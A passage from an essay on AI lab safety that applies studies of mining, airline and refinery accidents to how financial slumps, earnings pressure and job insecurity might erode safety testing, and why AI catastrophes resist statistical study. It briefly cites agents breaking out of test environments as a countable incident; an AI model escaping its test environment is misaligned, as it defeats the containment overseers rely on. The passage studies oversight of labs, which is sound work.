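| Boom | 200 | 6 | 1,200 |
| Slump across the whole industry | 100 | 15 | 1,500 |
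| One lab short of money, trying to keep up | 100 | 6 | 600 |

In this invented example, an industry-wide slump halves the safety team but leaves more time for safety work on each generation. If only one lab runs short of money and tries to match its rivals' pace, its safety work per generation falls by half. That lab could also give up on frontier models, as Argo gave up on cars, which would do less harm than either of the other two outcomes.

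The comparison with mining may be too optimistic. When copper prices fall, mines have less reason to hurry because the copper is worth less. A slump in AI sales would not necessarily make labs think that self-improving AI is worth less. A lab that still expected AI to start improving itself within two years might cut everything except the research leading to it. The main benefit of a slump, less pressure to hurry, could therefore be lost if managers still believed in self-improving AI after investors had stopped.

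Anthropic has also had investors' quarterly forecasts to meet since it listed its shares in November 2026. Charles and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Caskey and Ozel, which found higher injury rates at companies that barely met earnings forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. Together with Madsen's result, this suggests watching for hurried releases when a lab is close to its target, not only when it is in obvious trouble.

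Boone and van Ours's result suggests that AI company staff who fear dismissal in a slump may keep quiet about failed or skipped tests. During a boom, a researcher who resigns in protest can expect to find another well-paid job. Fewer public warnings in a slump would therefore be poor evidence that labs had become safer, and regulators would then have more need of inspectors and mandatory reports.

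### Injuries are countable, catastrophes are not

All these statistical studies need many accidents to compare. If accidents strike at random, it takes roughly 800 in each of two groups to tell a 10% difference between them from chance. Cohn and Wardlaw had injury records for tens of thousands of workplace-years. Rose's airlines averaged only 1.35 accidents a year and one fatal accident every six years, so even three decades of data left the estimates for fatal accidents imprecise. No frontier lab has yet caused a catastrophe, so this kind of study can't be done on AI catastrophes.

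Researchers could instead count smaller AI incidents, such as agents breaking out of a test environment. Rose did a similar study of airline incidents less serious than accidents. Higher profits were associated with fewer incidents among small and medium-sized airlines, as expected, but with more reported incidents among large ones, perhaps because careful companies report more. For the same reason, the AI labs that publish the most about their models' misbehaviour could look the most dangerous.

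Small accidents may also have different causes from large ones. An independent panel concluded that, before the Texas City explosion, BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury at its refineries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Fewer complaints about a chatbot may be as poor a guide to whether a lab can control a model that designs its own successor as fewer slips and falls were to whether a valve was worn.
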